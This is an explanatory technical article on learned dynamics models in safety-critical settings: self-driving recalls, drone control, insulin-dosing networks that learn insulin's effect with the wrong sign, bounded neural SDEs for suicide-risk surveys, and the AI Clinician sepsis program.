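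Other recent recalls had causes outside motion prediction, so even perfect forecasts of other vehicles' paths would not have fixed the faults. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers vehicles that could lose track of a person lying right beside them and then drive on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that might enter freeway construction zones at speed.

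In their reports on the bus, the pickup and the driveway, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox did not say whether the predictor that failed was a neural network. In the NHTSA form's field for the cause of the defect, Cruise and Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", and Zoox repeated that the prediction was wrongly confident. The cases are therefore good evidence of what a wrong prediction does in traffic, but only weak evidence about learned models in particular.

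### A learned ground effect with a limited slope

Learned models can also make a machine safer to control. A well-studied example is a drone landing in the disturbed air near the ground. In *Neural Lander* (2018), Guanya Shi, Xichen Shi and colleagues kept the standard equations for a four-rotor drone and trained a neural network to predict only the extra lift those equations miss.

The difficulty is that the missing force depends on the rotors' own thrust. Suppose that the drone needs a total upward force of 10 newtons. If u is the thrust and g(u) is the network's prediction of the extra force at the present height, the controller must solve

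u = 10 − g(u)

It does this by repeatedly putting its last value of u into the right-hand side to get the next one. Suppose the extra force is 20% of the thrust, so g(u) = 0.2u. Starting from 10, the values are 8, 8.4 and 8.32, which approach the right answer of 8.33. If the network has instead learned a steeper relationship, g(u) = 1.2u, the right answer is 4.55. Even starting close to it, at 5, the values are 4, 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, each further from the answer than the last.

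The network's Lipschitz constant is here the largest factor by which a change in thrust can change the predicted force. If this constant is below 1, the repeated calculation converges from any starting point. If it is above 1, the calculation may not converge, even if the network's predictions fit the recorded flights well.

Shi and colleagues used spectral normalisation to limit their network's Lipschitz constant. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The network's ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, which never increases the distance between two inputs. The product of the layers' largest singular values is therefore an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. If three layers can each stretch a vector by a factor of 2, the limit is 8, and dividing each layer's weights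 by about 2.5 lowers it to 0.5. Because the weights are scaled during training, the network fits the data as well as it can within the limit.

The limit on how steeply the network's output can change always holds, even for inputs that the training flights never covered. Shi and colleagues used it to prove that the drone's deviation from its planned path shrinks exponentially to a small remainder. The proof also assumes that the network's error in predicting the force stays below some bound, and that the commands do not change too much from one moment to the next. The size of the remainder is proportional to the error bound. Spectral normalisation does not guarantee that bound, so the network's accuracy still has to be tested. A tight limit can reduce accuracy if the real force changes more steeply than the network's output is allowed to.

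The 2018 preprint reports that in vertical landings of a real drone, the height error fell from 13 centimetres with a standard controller to zero with the learned one. The result concerns one drone and a modest task, but the work combines a proof about the controller with real flights.

### A drone model from three minutes of flight

The proof for the landing drone assumes a bound on the network's error. In *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data*, Djeumou, Neary and Topcu (2023) instead use a model that estimates where its own predictions are poor. They trained this model, a neural SDE, on three minutes of data from a manually flown hexacopter, a drone with six rotors.

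The drift, or average motion, combines the fixed equations of a rigid body with neural networks that learn what those equations leave open, such as how motor commands translate into thrust. The model therefore obeys some physical laws automatically. In the simpler test model of a weight on a spring, the rate of change of position always equals the velocity, because that relationship is written into the equation and only the acceleration is learned.

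The diffusion, or random motion, represents the model's uncertainty. It is a maximum noise level multiplied by factors between 0 and 1. Training pushes these factors to be lowest at the recorded data points and to rise with distance from them. When a planner samples several futures from the model, they spread out more as the plan moves into conditions further from the recorded data.

The known equations hold for every input, but Djeumou and colleagues impose the rise in noise only as a soft constraint, using penalties at points sampled near the data. The noise could in principle stay low in some region without training data.

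Trained on five noisy five-second recordings of the spring, the neural SDE was at least ten times as accurate near the training data as an ensemble of five networks without the built-in physics. A controller using the learned model flew the real hexacopter accurately along aggressive flight paths, at speeds and tilt angles nearly double the highest in the training data. The fixed equations probably explain much of this, since they remain true at any speed. The evidence consists of successful flights, with no stability proof like the one for the landing drone.

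### Learned simulators of whole scenes

Recent world models predict entire scenes, often as video, and developers use many of them as simulators. In March 2025, the British self-driving company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates video from the viewpoints of several car cameras for a chosen speed and steering. Engineers can use such a model to simulate rare traffic situations without staging them on a road.

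Robot developers can also replace part of a conventional simulator with a learned model. NVIDIA's *Advancing Robotics Development with Neural Dynamics in Newton* describes Neural Robot Dynamics, which replaces the component that solves the equations of motion, so a team can keep its existing training environments. NVIDIA, the model's developer, claims that it predicts stable states over long horizons and that teams can refine it with data from real robots. However, stable predictions can still be wrong. For example, a simulated robot can stay upright for a long time on a floor with the wrong friction.

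In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated scenes of moving and colliding balls. The generators predicted motion almost perfectly in scenes like those in training but failed when speeds or sizes fell outside the training range. Larger models and more data did not remove the failure. Given a ball at an unfamiliar speed, a generator tended to show it moving at a speed from the training data. Similarly, a network trained on moving cars can predict that a parked car will move.

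For *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical scenarios, gave video models the beginning of each, and compared the generated continuation with what had happened. They set 100 points as the level of agreement between two real recordings of the same scenario, and the best model scored below 30. The visual realism of a model's videos did not predict how well they followed physics. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not measure current systems.

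In both studies, the models continued a scene without receiving a steering or braking command. A driving simulator could pass such tests and still simulate brakes that stop a car faster than real ones would.

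## Insulin dosing with models that get the effect of insulin wrong

A learned model of blood glucose can make the basic mistake of predicting that insulin raises glucose. Insulin lowers it by helping cells take glucose from the blood and helping the liver store it. A model with this error can still do well on test data, because people usually take large doses of insulin with meals, and glucose usually rises after a meal.

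### A pump can stop insulin but cannot take it back

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so patients have to take it by injection or pump. They try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Low glucose is dangerous much sooner and can lead to a coma or death.

An automated insulin delivery system, also called an artificial pancreas, consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that connects them. The sensor typically takes a reading every five minutes. The pump delivers a small background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses. A hybrid system calculates mealtime boluses from the carbohydrates the wearer enters for each meal, whereas a fully closed-loop system works without this information.

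Insulin acts slowly, so the algorithm has to choose each dose to suit the glucose level an hour later. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan put the delay before insulin reaches the bloodstream at 20 to 30 minutes and its peak effect at about 75 minutes (*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*). Insulin keeps working for up to four hours.

An insulin pump that has given too much can stop giving more, but it cannot counteract the excess the way a car can brake. The hormone glucagon raises glucose, but in 2020 no commercial pump could dose it because no suitable form had a long enough shelf life. The wearer has to correct an overdose by eating or drinking something sugary, which is difficult for someone who is asleep or already confused.

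### How meals reverse the sign

Suppose a patient takes 6 units of insulin with a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. In the first hour, the meal raises her glucose by 120 mg/dL and the insulin lowers it by 60, or 10 per unit, so her glucose rises by 60. If a model is trained on her insulin doses and glucose readings but not her meals, its data show 6 units followed by a rise of 60, and it learns that each unit raises glucose by 10.

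This is confounding: a third factor, the meal, affects both the dose and the outcome. If c is the carbohydrate in grams and u the insulin in units, the true change in the first hour is

change = 2c − 10u

The patient takes one unit for every 10 grams, so c = 10u, and the change in her records is 20u − 10u = +10u. More records of the same habit reduce the uncertainty in the model's estimate without correcting it.

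Some doses do show the true effect. Patients also take correction boluses, without food, to bring down high glucose. Say that her records contain one 2-unit correction, followed by a fall of 20, for every 6-unit meal dose. The line through zero that best fits these records has a slope of

(6 × 60 − 2 × 20)/(6² + 2²) = +8

A least-squares fit gives large doses more weight, so the estimated effect of insulin has the wrong sign until correction doses outnumber meal doses by more than nine to one.

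Recording the meals may not be enough either. If the patient always takes exactly one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, a model in which each unit lowers glucose by 10 and each gram raises it by 2 fits her data perfectly. So does a model in which each unit raises glucose by 10 and carbohydrate has no effect, or even one in which each unit raises it by 30 and each gram lowers it by 2. The data can separate the two effects only if she sometimes takes insulin without food, eats without insulin or changes the ratio.

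### What the controller does when glucose is low

A controller uses the model in which each unit of insulin raises glucose by 10. The patient's glucose is 60 and the target is 100 in an hour, so the controller calculates a dose of (100 − 60)/10 = 4 units. The insulin actually lowers her glucose by 40 in that hour, to 20, which is low enough to put her in a coma.

Feedback normally corrects a controller's errors, but it amplifies them when the model has the sign of insulin's effect wrong. If her glucose is 45 after half an hour, it is further from the target than before, so the controller gives still more insulin. If her glucose is 250, the same model predicts that insulin would raise it further, so the controller gives none and leaves the high glucose untreated.

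A rule that the predicted glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL would not protect the patient. The model predicts that insulin raises glucose, so following the rule would require a dose. A safeguard has to work without the model's prediction, for instance by shutting off insulin whenever the measured glucose is low.

### Networks trained on real patients

In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) checked whether networks trained on real data get the effect of insulin wrong. The data came from the observation period of a clinical trial in people aged 11 to 57 with type 1 diabetes. Each participant had an average of 38 days of sensor and pump records. The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in one place and 29 in another.

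Each network received the last half-hour of glucose readings and insulin doses and predicted glucose an hour later. The researchers excluded stretches of data in which a meal was recorded between the last input and the predicted reading. The remaining data could still include meals during the input half-hour and unrecorded meals at any time.

The study compared three designs. The first was an ordinary network with two layers of eight neurons. The second split the first layer to process glucose and insulin separately before combining them, as physiological models do. The third had the same split, but training also restricted the signs of certain weights. Weights leading out of the insulin inputs could not be positive, and later weights on the same paths could not be negative. Whenever a training step gave one of these weights the wrong sign, the program set it to zero. With these restrictions,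 extra insulin can never raise the prediction.

| Model | Root-mean-square error, mg/dL | Predictions within 20% | More insulin can raise predicted glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| Split first layer | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| Split first layer with fixed signs | 46 | 61% | No |
| Assume glucose stays the same | 56 | 58% | No |

The right sign cost almost nothing in accuracy, and nobody could have picked out the safe network from the test errors alone.

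Kushner and colleagues filled in the last column for the networks using a mathematical search instead of sampling. They gave two copies of a network identical inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. They then subtracted the first copy's prediction from the second's and computed the largest possible difference. If that difference is zero or less, extra insulin never raises the prediction anywhere in the region searched.

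The search can cover infinitely many inputs because each neuron in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. The whole network therefore amounts to a set of linear equations plus an on-or-off choice for each neuron, which standard optimisation software can handle. The search region included all glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL that changed by no more than 25 mg/dL in five minutes, with one insulin dose of up to 5 units and otherwise only basal insulin.

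For the split network without fixed signs, an extra 0.1 units of insulin given 15 minutes earlier could raise the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL, a slope of 250 mg/dL per unit in the wrong direction. The ordinary network also failed, but the third network passed.

The search first produced a zigzag of glucose readings that patients seldom have. To check whether the failure also occurred with realistic readings, Kushner and colleagues repeated the search with the glucose inputs fixed to 10,800 sequences from the trial. The worst violations were almost as large. In one recorded sequence, glucose drifted from 81 to 72 and then dropped to 43. Raising a single insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the predicted glucose an hour later from 181 to 208.

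That last drop, 29 mg/dL in five minutes, is faster than the limit the researchers set for plausible readings and may be a sensor error. But sensors also make errors when patients use them, and a controller would receive the same reading.

These figures are worst cases. The paper does not report what share of the 10,800 sequences contained a violation, so we cannot tell how often a controller would encounter one. Violations were larger when glucose was normal or low, where extra insulin does the most harm, than when it was between 180 and 300. Nearly half the training readings were above 180, where patients take correction doses without food, and only 6% were below 70.

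The proof for the third, fixed-sign network shows only that its prediction never rises with the insulin dose, so a network that ignored insulin completely would also pass. The fixed-sign network reacted less strongly to insulin than the other two, and a model that underestimates insulin's effect can lead a controller to overdose. Tying predictions to a reference model, as Sridhar and colleagues did for both insulin and cars, also limits the size of an error.

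### A controller built on such networks

The split design comes from a 2018 study by Dutta and colleagues, who used it inside model predictive control to dose insulin. They trained several networks to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. One predicted the average, and others gave a low and a high estimate. The controller chose doses that kept the predicted average near a target, the low estimate above the hypoglycaemic range and the high estimate below a ceiling.

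Their real data covered 40 nights from each of 17 patients. They discarded the first three hours of every night, which removed most of the influence of dinner and the insulin taken with it. They also discarded nights when a patient had eaten to treat low glucose. This cleaning makes a network less likely to learn that insulin raises glucose, so the failures Kushner and colleagues found do not show that the controller's networks had the same fault. It also removes nights when glucose fell dangerously low, the nights a safe controller most needs to predict.

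In 2,580 simulations, the controller kept glucose in range 73% of the time, with low glucose in 2% of cases. Some simulated patients came from an established set of physiological equations, and others were neural networks trained on the same patient data as the controller's model. Tests on the neural-network patients can miss a reversed sign, because if the patient network and the controller's model both learned that insulin raises glucose, the simulated patient would recover as the controller predicted.

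### The most accurate model and its effect of insulin

Clinical trials collect unusually careful records, but *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Emerson, McConville and Guy, 2023) uses records from daily life, taken from insulin delivery systems that the donors had assembled themselves. From 184 donors, the researchers selected 18 whose software logged every dose, and these 18 contributed about 1.6 million readings.

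The study compared three models that predict the next glucose reading, five minutes ahead. The first was a deep recurrent network that learned from four-hour stretches of data. The second was a small network constrained so that carbohydrate raises predicted glucose and insulin lowers it. The third was the Hovorka model, a widely used set of physiological equations. The deep network had the lowest error in every situation tested, including meals, exercise and low glucose. Its median error was 1.9 mg/dL lower than the constrained network's and 3.5 mg/dL lower than the Hovorka model's.

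The researchers then estimated how much each input contributed to the deep network's predictions. Insulin's net contribution over the four hours after a dose was +0.08 ± 0.04, so the network, which was the most accurate model, treated insulin as raising glucose overall. It got part of the timing right, as insulin's contribution was most negative 45 to 55 minutes after a dose, close to the real peak. But it also treated insulin as raising glucose sharply after five minutes, before injected insulin can have any real effect. It made the opposite error with carbohydrate, which appeared to lower glucose 95 minutes after a meal.

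Unlike the networks in the trial-data study, this one received the recorded meals. Timing probably explains much of the confusion. Users usually log a meal and its insulin at the same time, but the food raises glucose before the insulin lowers it. The network had attributed some of the early rise to insulin and some of the later fall to food.

Emerson and colleagues tried to repair the data in two ways. They first removed days with unusual carbohydrate totals, reasoning that a low total meant unrecorded meals. This reduced the error in the learned effect of insulin but increased the error for carbohydrate. They then used the Hovorka equations to find rises that no recorded meal explained and added a meal at each one, raising the average from 5.3 to 6.7 meals a day. This improved both learned effects. The paper's text describes insulin's effect as negative over the full four hours after either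 repair, but its table gives +0.41 for the fourth hour with the added meals. The false rise at five minutes remained after both repairs.

### How far to trust the attribution

The +0.08 comes from Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. For each input, SHAP estimates how the prediction changes when that input takes its actual value instead of a reference value, averaged over combinations of the other inputs. SHAP assumes that the inputs vary independently, but in these records large insulin doses tend to come with carbohydrate. It therefore evaluates the network on combinations that the data rarely contain, such as a large dose without food, and the network's predictions there may be close to arbitrary.

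This is a weakness in a description of typical predictions, but it matters less for dosing, because a controller considering a correction dose runs the model on that same combination. The small size of the net effect is a stronger reason for caution. The effect is about twice its margin of error and is an average over 1,000 sampled sequences from one type of network.

The two studies support each other because their weaknesses differ. Kushner and colleagues changed a dose and calculated the new prediction without using an attribution method, but they looked only for worst cases in very small networks. Emerson and colleagues examined typical behaviour in a larger network with a less exact tool.

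### The case against constraints at low glucose

In the second study, both models with the right physiology built in did worst when glucose was low, with median errors of 6.5 mg/dL for the constrained network and 8.4 mg/dL for the Hovorka equations. The unconstrained deep network's advantage over both was also largest there, so someone who wants accurate warnings of low glucose might reasonably choose it.

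Emerson and colleagues suspect that unrecorded snacks explain this. The usual treatment for low glucose is 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate without insulin, and many users do not log it, so the records show glucose rising from 60 to 100 with no recorded cause. A constrained model cannot account for the rise, but an unconstrained one can learn that low glucose tends to recover.

If this explanation is correct, the deep network's forecast is right only when somebody eats the snack. A patient who is awake and has juice at hand will probably recover as predicted, but one who is asleep may not, and a controller that relies on the forecast will not reduce her insulin.

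The snack explanation remains untested, and the constrained models had other disadvantages. The constrained network was much simpler than the deep one, and the Hovorka equations used each person's weight and otherwise standard values, rather than values fitted to that person's glucose records. Kushner and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two split networks that differed only in the sign constraint, and found no meaningful loss of accuracy. However, they did not report accuracy separately for low glucose, so their result does not show whether the constraint reduces accuracy there.

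### Digital twins with physiology built in

A digital twin is a model fitted to one person, on which researchers can try out treatments. In *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025) aimed to combine known physiology with individual data.

They started with a model of an average patient, made of ten small neural networks. Each network stands in for one equation of a physiological model, such as the rate at which insulin passes from under the skin into the blood, and receives only the quantities in that equation. This model was trained entirely on simulated patients, whose meals and doses are known exactly. Then, for each of 394 real people, they trained another network on two weeks of data, including heart rate and sleep. It adds a personal correction to the rate at which glucose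 changes:

next glucose = present glucose + (average rate + personal correction) × time step

The records of real meals were poor here too. Participants reported 44,133 meals. The researchers applied a meal-detection algorithm and checked the reports against insulin doses, which brought the total to 51,497. Only 11,205 of the original entries kept both their reported size and time.

On data from later weeks, the twins reproduced the participants' overall results well:

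| Share of time | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| In range, 70 to 180 mg/dL | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Below 70 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Above 180 | 22.6% | 22.4% |

All three differences were within margins the researchers had set in advance: 5 percentage points for time in range and time above range, and 1 point for time below range. Twins built from fitted physiological equations did worse on low glucose, with 7.1% of time below 70 mg/dL.

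The twins matched participants less closely around meals and during physical activity, the situations that matter most for safety. Around meals, participants spent 3.4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and their twins 1.9%. During physical activity, the figures were 3.8% and 2.7%. Neither pair of figures passed the equivalence test. A treatment tested on these twins would therefore look safer than it is. Even when the totals match closely, a twin's glucose can be wrong at a given moment. Predictions an hour ahead were typically off by 41 mg/dL, not much better than the 46 mg/dL of the small networks from 2020, although the datasets differ.

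Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues checked the average-patient model with the same two-copy search as in the 2020 study. For each of the ten networks, they tested whether the output rises or falls with each input as the matching equation requires. Two networks passed completely, and the other eight had violations too small to matter in practice, at most 0.02 mg/dL for the network that governs blood glucose.

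The published check covers only the average-patient model, not the personal corrections, which have no sign constraints. If a stronger insulin effect lowers the average rate by 2 mg/dL per minute but raises the personal correction by 3, the twin's glucose rises. The researchers simulated the twins' responses to different meals and doses but reported the results as medians and middle ranges, which would hide a few twins with a reversed effect.

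Even for the average patient, a model can have the correct sign in each part and still get the direction of insulin's overall effect wrong. Insulin moves glucose from the blood into the tissues, which lowers blood glucose, but some of that glucose returns and raises it. The overall direction depends on the relative sizes of these two flows, which the sign check does not test.

*PhysioSeq2Seq* (Tran, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later forecasting model, trained on the same exercise study, that uses physiology without requiring the network to reproduce it. A recurrent network had underestimated glucose by an average of 24.5 mg/dL at the end of a four-hour rollout. The new method selects, from 300 sets of physiological equations, the one that best matches a patient's last three hours. The network receives the quantities calculated from those equations and predicts all four hours at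 once. This reduced the bias to 10.6 mg/dL in 74 people whose data were not used in training. The equations assume that the patient neither eats nor takes another bolus during the forecast, so the tested model forecasts a single future and does not compare doses.

### What pumps use, and what trials have tested

Authorised pumps mostly use simpler methods. Dutta and colleagues noted that Medtronic's 670G, an early system on the US market, uses proportional-integral-derivative control. This method sets the dose from how far glucose is from its target, how much that gap has accumulated over time and how fast it is changing. It has no patient model that could learn the wrong sign for insulin's effect, and an engineer has fixed the direction of every response. CamAPS FX, which grew out of research at Cambridge, and Insulet's Omnipod 5 use model predictive control with fairly simple equations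 adjusted to the wearer.

As publicly described, none of these three systems uses a neural network's glucose predictions to set doses, though manufacturers keep many details private. The equations in the last two have settings that depend on the wearer's data, such as the daily insulin requirement, so they are learned models in a limited sense.

The University of Virginia's Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas has controlled insulin in people, but its network imitates an existing controller rather than predicting the effect of insulin. The original controller is based on differential equations of human metabolism, according to the trial's registry record as copied in BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. In the 2023 trial of 15 people, the network was safe and kept glucose in range for nearly as much of the time as the original did, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding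 AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). The network also needs far less computing power, which suits a small pump.

A second Virginia-style system, AIDANET, dosed without meal announcements. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot trial by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults used it for a week. Their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time without meal announcements, and below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500 for the version it replaced. In a comparison on past data, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

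That is close imitation, at least in recorded situations. If the pump doses every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day.

The networks in these trials learned to imitate a controller whose equations already specify that insulin lowers glucose. The trials therefore did not test whether a dynamics model learned from patient data can choose doses safely. With 15 and 6 participants, they were also too small to rule out rare dangerous doses.

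Much of the confusion comes from not knowing when a person has eaten. A third team, in Oregon, addressed this in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) by combining model predictive control with a network that detects meals and recommends a dose. The network detected 83.3% of meals, on average 26 minutes late. About one in six detections was false, and a false detection can lead the system to give insulin for a meal the person didn't eat.

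The Virginia team hopes to go beyond imitation. In the University of Virginia's *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (2024), Boris Kovatchev, who leads the work, says that a neural network could learn from the person wearing the system. The team also hopes to use data from thousands of users. Those data would include unlogged meals and snacks, so a network that learned the effect of insulin from them could again learn the wrong sign.

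## Forecasts of impossible patient states and untried treatments

Glucose is easier to model than much else in medicine, because a sensor measures it every five minutes and insulin is known to lower it. A model of someone's mood has to learn from a few survey answers a day, and it can predict an answer that the survey doesn't offer. When a model of severe infection learns from the treatments doctors happened to give, it can recommend one that few of them tried.

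### A forecast of 12 out of 10

Researchers who study suicide risk send short surveys to people's phones, because suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours. Most questions ask for a rating from 0 to 10. In *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations on Compact State Spaces*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) model the answers with a neural SDE. They warn that an unconstrained neural SDE can produce impossible values, such as suicidal thoughts with an intensity of 12 out of 10.

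The impossible value would not show in the fitted model's predicted answers. The SDE describes an underlying state, and a separate formula converts that state into a probability for each survey answer from 0 to 10, so an underlying state of 12 comes out as an answer of 10. The error would still delay any improvement in the forecast. If the drift lowers the state by 1 per hour, the most likely answer stays at 10 for two and a half hours.

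Clipping a forecast at 10 has the same weakness, and it also distorts the probabilities. If a model puts a 30% chance on values above 10, clipping moves the whole 30% to exactly 10. A fault in the model then becomes a warning that the patient may soon report the worst possible answer. The 30% may have belonged at 6 or 7, but readers can't tell from the forecast.

Another repair is to pass an unlimited variable y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output stays between two limits. With

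x = 10/(1 + e^(−y))

x can never leave the range from 0 to 10. But the curve is nearly flat at both ends. A small change in y changes x by x(10 − x)/10 times as much, which is 2.5 times at x = 5 and only about 0.1 times at x = 9.9. If y falls by 1 per hour, x takes 4.6 hours to get from 9.9 to 5, and from 9.999 it takes 9.2 hours. This is a poor description of an urge that can pass within an hour. A network could compensate with a very strong drift near the limits, but the strength it needs grows without bound, which makes the equation numerically unstable.

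Lu and colleagues started randomly weighted networks at 99% of the permitted range. The unconstrained versions soon left the range, and the sigmoid versions stayed stuck near the range's upper limit.

### The boundary test with random motion

When a model includes random shocks, checking that the drift does not point outward at the edge is no longer enough. In a short time h, the drift moves the state by an amount proportional to h, while the shocks move it by an amount proportional to √h, which is much larger when h is small. For example, if a state at the edge value of 10 has an inward drift of 1 per hour and a diffusion of 1, then in 0.0001 hours the drift moves it by 0.0001 and a typical shock moves it by 0.01. About half of the shocks point outward, so no finite drift can keep the state inside.

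The test that Lu and colleagues use, adapted from a 1995 theorem by Anna Milian, therefore has two conditions. At each face of the region, the drift must not point outward, and the diffusion must have no component across the face. For a region with flat sides, and for a drift and diffusion that do not change too steeply, the state stays inside with probability 1 if and only if both conditions hold. On the interval from 0 to 10, they are

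f(0) ≥ 0, f(10) ≤ 0 and g(0) = g(10) = 0

Consider a model that pulls a patient's rating towards 4:

dx = 0.5(4 − x) dt + dW

The model's drift is +2 at x = 0 and −3 at x = 10, which meets the first condition, but its diffusion is 1 everywhere, which violates the second. Replacing the constant diffusion with 0.04x(10 − x) keeps it at 1 in the middle of the range but reduces it to zero at both ends, so the model meets both conditions. Unlike the sigmoid, this model still drifts inward at the limits, so a rating of 10 can fall quickly.

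With several survey questions, random shocks may move the patient's state along a boundary of the allowed range but not across it. When stress is at its limit of 10, the shocks must not affect stress, but the urge to die can still fluctuate. The same test works for option prices, where rules against riskless profit set the boundaries.

### Blending a network with a safe rule

A designer could write a new formula for every problem, as in the example above, but Lu and colleagues give a construction that makes almost any drift and diffusion pass. It blends the network with a simple rule that is known to be safe:

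new drift = w(x) f(x) + (1 − w(x)) c(x)

new diffusion = w(x) g(x)

The weight w is 0 on the boundary, so the network has no influence there, and close to 1 well inside it, where the network has almost complete control. The term c is a drift that points towards the centre.

In a simple version on the interval from 0 to 10, w is the distance to the nearest limit, capped at 1. Suppose that near the upper limit c is −3 and the network predicts a drift of +2 and a diffusion of 1, which would soon carry the state past 10.

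| x | w | New drift | New diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | +2 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues use a smoother weight, and training determines how quickly it changes. The method also works on equations an expert wrote by hand. Their general weight becomes awkward for regions with many faces, but for survey ratings they avoid this problem by treating each question separately.

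The proof applies to the equation in continuous time, but a solver's steps can still land outside the permitted range. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested a safeguard that gives the networks the nearest permitted state when this happens.

### Results on real surveys

The main data came from SMART, a study that enrolled 623 people with suicidal thoughts or recent suicidal behaviour at two Boston-area hospitals. Participants received surveys six times a day for three months. Lu and colleagues modelled the ratings of stress, negative feelings, desire to escape and urge to die for the 201 people with at least 20 usable observations. They also used three years of data from GLOBEM, which surveyed American undergraduates once or twice a week for ten weeks.

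The models learned from the first half of each study period and forecast the second. Each score below is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the real answers, so a score closer to zero is better. "Clipping" means the solver safeguard, which changes the networks' inputs but not the state itself.

| Data | Plain neural SDE | Plain with clipping | Blended | Blended with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
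| SMART | −226.5 | −218.2 | −189.2 | −187.6 |
| Students, 2019 | −423.5 | −182.7 | −124.2 | −103.7 |
| Students, 2020 | −558.0 | −268.4 | −96.1 | −95.1 |
| Students, 2021 | −246.9 | −120.5 | −93.9 | −93.7 |

The blended models did best on all four datasets. On the SMART data, the plain model's drift passed the test at every boundary point sampled, but its diffusion failed at all of them, so checking only the drift would not have revealed the problem.

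Clipping closed 22% of the gap between the plain and blended models on SMART, and between 63% and 83% of it on the student data. Lu and colleagues call these gains modest, which is fair for SMART but not for the student data.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain because Lu and colleagues fixed part of each model's uncertainty at a low value. Otherwise, all forecasts become vague over long periods and the differences between the dynamics are hard to see. The choice is reasonable for comparing dynamics, but it penalises a poor model that would otherwise have made less certain forecasts. They also did not test the sigmoid on the real surveys. Even the blended models could not reliably forecast a patient's answers through the whole second half of the study, and a better forecast of survey answers would not by itself prevent a suicide attempt.

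### The AI Clinician

A forecast can keep every value within its possible range and still be wrong about a treatment that rarely appears in the data. The best-known example in medicine concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

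*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. As *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes, they trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients, split each record into four-hour blocks, and assigned every block to one of 750 patient states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments. The program's learned dynamics model is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under each treatment. The program then calculated which treatments would give the best expected 90-day survival, on a scale from −100 to +100.

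Such a table has unreliable entries for rare treatments. If doctors gave an unusual dose only twice in some state and both patients recovered, its success rate calculated by counting is 100%. In the records analysed in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. On a grid of this kind, the 20 treatments that include a vasopressor share the other 15% of decisions, an average of 0.75% each.

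Komorowski and colleagues had therefore limited the program to treatments that doctors gave relatively often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had, which in a state with 300 recorded decisions means at most 15 decisions.

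Komorowski and colleagues' 2019 article replied to *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), which questioned both the program's doses and the evidence for them. To evaluate a policy that nobody has followed, researchers reweight recorded patients so that those whose real treatment agreed with the policy count most. Jeter and colleagues showed that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher on this measure than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the no-drug policy's score is based only on patients well enough to need no drugs. They argued that their program did not benefit from the same bias, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

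Their answer explains the odd result but also shows how badly the measure can mislead. The measure is also weaker for long treatments. If doctors agree with a policy half the time at each of 14 decisions, only about one patient in 16,000 receives treatment that matches it throughout. Komorowski and colleagues themselves call this kind of evaluation "a very difficult problem".

They also tested the dynamics model directly by simulating 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' own policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This close match provides little evidence about the recommended doses, because the simulation used the treatments that doctors usually choose. A table built by counting those treatments and their outcomes should reproduce the average outcome.

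The original paper also plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. The 2019 reply concedes that these plots averaged the gap over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

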